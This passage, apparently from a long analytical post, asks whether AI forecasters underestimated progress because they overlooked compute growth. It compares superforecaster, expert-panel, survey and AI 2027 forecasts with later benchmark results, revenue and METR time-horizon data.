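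The superforecasters plainly did not believe the model. With their own inputs it gave a 53% chance by 2070, but they gave 3.75%. Their inputs account for about 23% of the gap between Epoch AI's 76% and their 3.75%, measured in log-odds, which handle small probabilities better than percentage points do. For the experts, the share is about 19%. If the superforecasters had adopted Epoch AI's inputs and kept their other doubts equally strong, their forecast would have risen to only about 10%.

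The comparison somewhat overstates how much of the superforecasters' doubt came from factors other than compute. Hadshar could not use their forecasts of chip prices because the tournament's question did not match the model's input, so she kept Epoch AI's more optimistic hardware estimates. In Cotra's model, where she did use those forecasts, the superforecasters' numbers gave roughly 35%, which is still more than nine times their own answer.

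The two probabilities also describe different events. The model estimates when someone will train an AI system that could transform the economy if widely used, while the survey question was about the economic growth itself. A superforecaster could expect such a system by 2070 and still doubt that growth would follow, because companies may adopt it slowly, governments may restrict it, or the economy may run short of things that AI cannot supply. If the superforecasters accepted the model's 53%, their answer would imply a 7% chance that such a system, once trained, leads to growth that fast by 2070. The same calculation gives 25% for the experts.

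We should not read much into the exact figure of 3.75% for 2070, either. In the main part of the tournament, the superforecasters' median for the same growth by 2100 was only 2.75%, even though that allows thirty more years. The model's results have also shifted. Epoch AI revised its estimates of spending growth and algorithmic progress in October 2023, and the median in the published version changed from 2036 to 2029.

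The survey does not separate doubt about when a developer will train an AI system able to do most scientific work from doubt about how fast the economy would grow if one did. To separate them, someone would have to ask the same people about each.

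## Forecasts made after compute growth became common knowledge

By the end of 2024 the growth of training compute was widely known. OpenAI had published its analysis six years earlier, Epoch AI had measured the trend several times, and the press had reported plans for a $100 billion data center. If forecasters had predicted advances too late mainly because they overlooked this growth, their later forecasts should not have had the same error.

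Most of the later forecasts look only a year or two ahead. A forecaster who ignored compute growth for one year would be 0.7 orders of magnitude short, compared with 5.3 for one who held the budget fixed for ten years. A short-range forecast that is still too low therefore suggests some other mistake, but an accurate one is little evidence that the forecaster understood budgets.

### The survey about 2025

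Around the start of 2025, a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. Most respondents came from the AI Digest's newsletter and its followers on X. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Few groups were more likely to have heard about compute growth or to believe in fast progress.

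About half of the survey concerned five tests of skills useful in AI research. The last column of the table shows how much of the actual improvement the median respondent expected. The starting scores include o3, a model OpenAI announced in December 2024, though some respondents answered before the announcement.

| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Share of the gain expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
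| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench, professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

Two medians were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The OSWorld comparison is loose because the test's makers changed most of its tasks during the year. These forecasts were much more accurate than the ones tournament participants made for their tests, but the tournament forecasts looked two or three years ahead and came from different people, so we can't credit the improvement to better knowledge of compute.

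The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI read the rationales of a few dozen respondents and suggested two causes. Some respondents had not extrapolated from existing scores and wrote only that the test looked hard. Others expected companies not to publicize high scores, because a model that wins hacking competitions invites scrutiny. The second group misjudged what companies would publicize, and a perfect forecast of training compute would not have corrected that.

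Before o3, the record score on FrontierMath was 2%, and the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result. After o3 raised the record to about 24%, the median forecast rose to about 10% above the eventual result. Respondents revised their forecasts because they saw a higher test score, without needing a new compute figure.

Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Many reasoned that models would struggle to invent new threats, and overlooked how much a model could help someone with basic training.

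The survey's median forecast for company revenue was about half the true figure. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on numbers from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, which even from the correct starting point gives at most $19.2 billion, well below the actual $30.4 billion. Of the 80% intervals that respondents gave for revenue, only 58% contained the result, compared with 87% for RE-Bench. So respondents who knew the revenue trend and applied it still forecast too little, because growth sped up.

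Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the five tests than the rest, though the difference was well within what chance could produce. They should have scored better if awareness of fast growth improved forecasts.

### The expert panel

Since the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute has set up a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round of forecasts the panel made between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

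OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, so the forecast for 2030 came true about five years early. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. GPT-5.2's score came from a single quarter's problems, and there were only 15, as a reader noted in a comment under the institute's post. The model solved five, two more than the best earlier models had solved combined. A model that could solve 14% of such problems would get five or more of 15 right about one time in twenty. Since companies test many models, the chance that at least one of them gets a score that high by luck is greater. Later problem sets may also be harder, but the institute counts the highest score, so the answer can't fall below 33%.

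The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's spring 2026 forecasts of how long a task AI would be able to complete. It uses METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, which was 1.5 hours when the round opened on 20 April. For the end of 2026, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the round closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. AI had then made nearly all the progress that the median expert expected by December, with more than seven months to go.

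The same panelists also dated a horizon of eight hours, so we can see what they thought would happen to the trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months is a doubling every seven months or so. The median expert then put eight hours in 2030. From 3.4 hours that takes only

log₂(8/3.4) = 1.23 doublings

spread over three to four years, or one doubling every 29 to 39 months. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, which implies 10 to 20 months per doubling. These medians come from separate questions, so no single panelist need have believed both. Still, the typical expert appears to have known the current pace and expected it to slow to about a quarter of that, starting within the year.

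The panel did forecast one quantity related to compute, the capacity of very large data centers worldwide. The median expert expected it to reach 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. That is within the International Energy Agency's projected range of 62 to 108, so experts were not ignoring the construction boom. But these data centers run ordinary cloud services as well as AI, and their capacity in gigawatts doesn't reflect gains from more efficient chips.

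Todd (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compared several groups' forecasts with the progress of the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18.

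In March 2025, Todd argued that all four sources of progress he could identify would keep working through 2028: larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), more computing while a model answers, and better software for running models as agents. So far they have. He also calculated what a continuation of the trend would imply for the end of 2026. Those figures were too low, even though he had considered compute and did not expect it to run out.

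### Forecasts that ran early

Some forecasters erred in the other direction. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI advances from unreliable assistants in mid-2025 to superintelligence in 2027. In the scenario, companies automate their own research, which then accelerates.

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, using the numbers in it, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). The post expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means that events kept to the scenario's schedule. The overall pace was about 0.65, at which an event that the scenario placed 20 months after publication would take 31 months. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who wrote the post, added a note that newer data put the pace nearer 0.75.

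By August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%. It had by then dropped the oldest predictions from its calculation, including those for mid-2025 test scores. One of these was among the scenario's clearest misses, a forecast of 85% on SWE-bench Verified when the best actual score was 74.5%. Dropping these predictions may therefore explain part of the apparent catching-up.

The scenario's predictions about compute were among its most accurate. Seven of the 15 predictions graded in February concerned compute, and most were on pace. The average pace was 65% when predictions were weighted by category and 75% when each counted equally. The forecasters preferred to weight by category because, they explained, most of their uncertainty about dates comes from what a given amount of compute will achieve. The possible exception among the compute predictions was the size of the largest training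 run. The forecasters guessed that no leading company had made one substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, though they were very unsure, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's was more than twice as large.

AI 2027 is a fairly direct test of the weak-link view because its compute figures were roughly correct, yet it still forecast AI progress about a third faster than what occurred, based on the estimate that actual progress ran at 75% of the forecast pace. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, however, forecasting $18 billion when the actual figure was about $20 billion.

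These forecasters have since moved their dates back and forth. They became more cautious in 2025. Then Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The date marks when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. By November, he expected the explosive phase in 2027 after all, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

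The group's model still runs on effective compute, but it no longer has a way to work out the requirement from compute alone. It infers the requirement from measures of what AI already does, such as how much it speeds up programmers. In August Kokotajlo put this speedup at 2 times, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and thought an automated coder would need a speedup of 20. The excess has to rise from 1 to 19, so

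log₂ 19 = 4.2 doublings × 5 months ≈ 21 months

which gives spring 2028. The calculation contains no FLOP at all. If the doubling time were 3.5 months, as the group derives from Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, the date would be around the end of 2027.

Others think even these forecasts are far too fast. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests select for tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He cites OpenAI and Google data on how their staff use AI, where tasks are messier and AI handles only much shorter ones. In OpenAI's data, the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's chart would predict. Anthropic has not released comparable data. If Naam is right, a forecast can be too slow for test scores and too fast for useful work in the same year.

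### Faster progress on steady compute

The best evidence on whether compute drove progress comes from comparing its growth with a measure of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests on one scale, which puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score has since risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year among non-reasoning models. It fits a single trend of fivefold growth a year to the training compute of frontier language models since 2020, including this period.

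A few individual models make the mismatch plainer.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 137.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 146.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 150.0 |

GPT-4.5 used ten times the compute of GPT-4 and two years of better methods, and scored 11 points higher. Less than six months later, GPT-5 scored another 12 points higher with roughly half of GPT-4.5's compute. By June 2026 the best score was 162.5, although Grok 4's training run was still the largest known.

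A forecaster in September 2024 who knew exactly how training compute would grow, and who extended the trend for the older kind of model, would still have badly underestimated progress. The forecast for June 2026 would have been about 143.7, almost 19 points too low, which equals three years of progress at the old rate.

Growth in compute might explain only about a quarter of the current 14 points a year. Before reasoning models, compute grew fivefold a year (0.70 orders of magnitude) and algorithms improved about 2.7-fold (0.43), so compute accounted for 62% of the growth in effective compute. If it accounted for the same share of the 6 points a year gained then, it contributed 3.7 points a year, and the estimate assumes it still does. It also assumes that a point means the same thing throughout the scale, which nobody can verify.

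The extra speed must come from something that changed, and final-run compute is unlikely to explain it, but this does not show that computing power stopped mattering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lists several changes that came within a few months of each other. Models began producing reasoning steps, developers did far more reinforcement learning, and they let models use much more compute for each answer. That last change is also an increase in compute, used after training. Reinforcement learning also needs many experiments, which use compute, and total spending on chips kept rising. Companies' total computing budgets were probably again a better guide to progress than the largest training run. The AI Futures Project has itself called the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

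The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI checked four measures by fitting curves to early data and testing how well each curve predicted later results. The index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score had all sped up. After the break, the trend for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no change, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. WeirdML gives models five attempts at a problem and no outside tools. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies have trained their models hardest.

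An earlier Epoch AI analysis placed the break in the index in April 2024, about five months before the first reasoning models came out. If that date is right, reasoning models don't explain all of the speedup.

### Knowing the trend without relying on it

Not knowing that compute was growing fast can hardly explain these errors. Some forecasters knew about the trend but left it out of their reasoning, and others included it but expected it to end.

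The Cybench respondents who wrote that the test looked hard are the clearest example of forecasters leaving out a trend. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, makes a similar complaint about autumn 2026. Many people moved their forecast dates earlier after METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, and many of these changes look to him like late updates on evidence people already had. The complaint is fair for some individuals, but that evidence was about what models could do, so knowing about compute growth would not have prevented their surprise.

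The panelists seem more likely to have expected growth to end. An expert who allows seven months for the present doubling and more than two years for the next has noticed the trend and decided not to extrapolate it. There are good reasons for this, and the AI Futures Project itself expects training compute to grow more slowly, which delays its forecast dates by several months to a year. We can't tell whether the panelists were thinking of compute, since they might equally have expected longer tasks to be harder in some new way.

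Forecasters can also accept steep trends in both compute and test scores and still expect human-level AI to arrive late. Epoch AI's review of the 2025 survey mentions Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Much of his disagreement with Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, is about how closely test scores track progress towards human-level AI.

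The METR report describes a source of progress that training-compute data don't capture. According to Mother Jones, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. One of its co-founders, Sam McCandlish, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. Outsiders can't check the figure, and it describes only one company. If it is even roughly right, a forecaster who correctly predicts the compute used in every 2027 training run could still expect AI capabilities to arrive later than they do.
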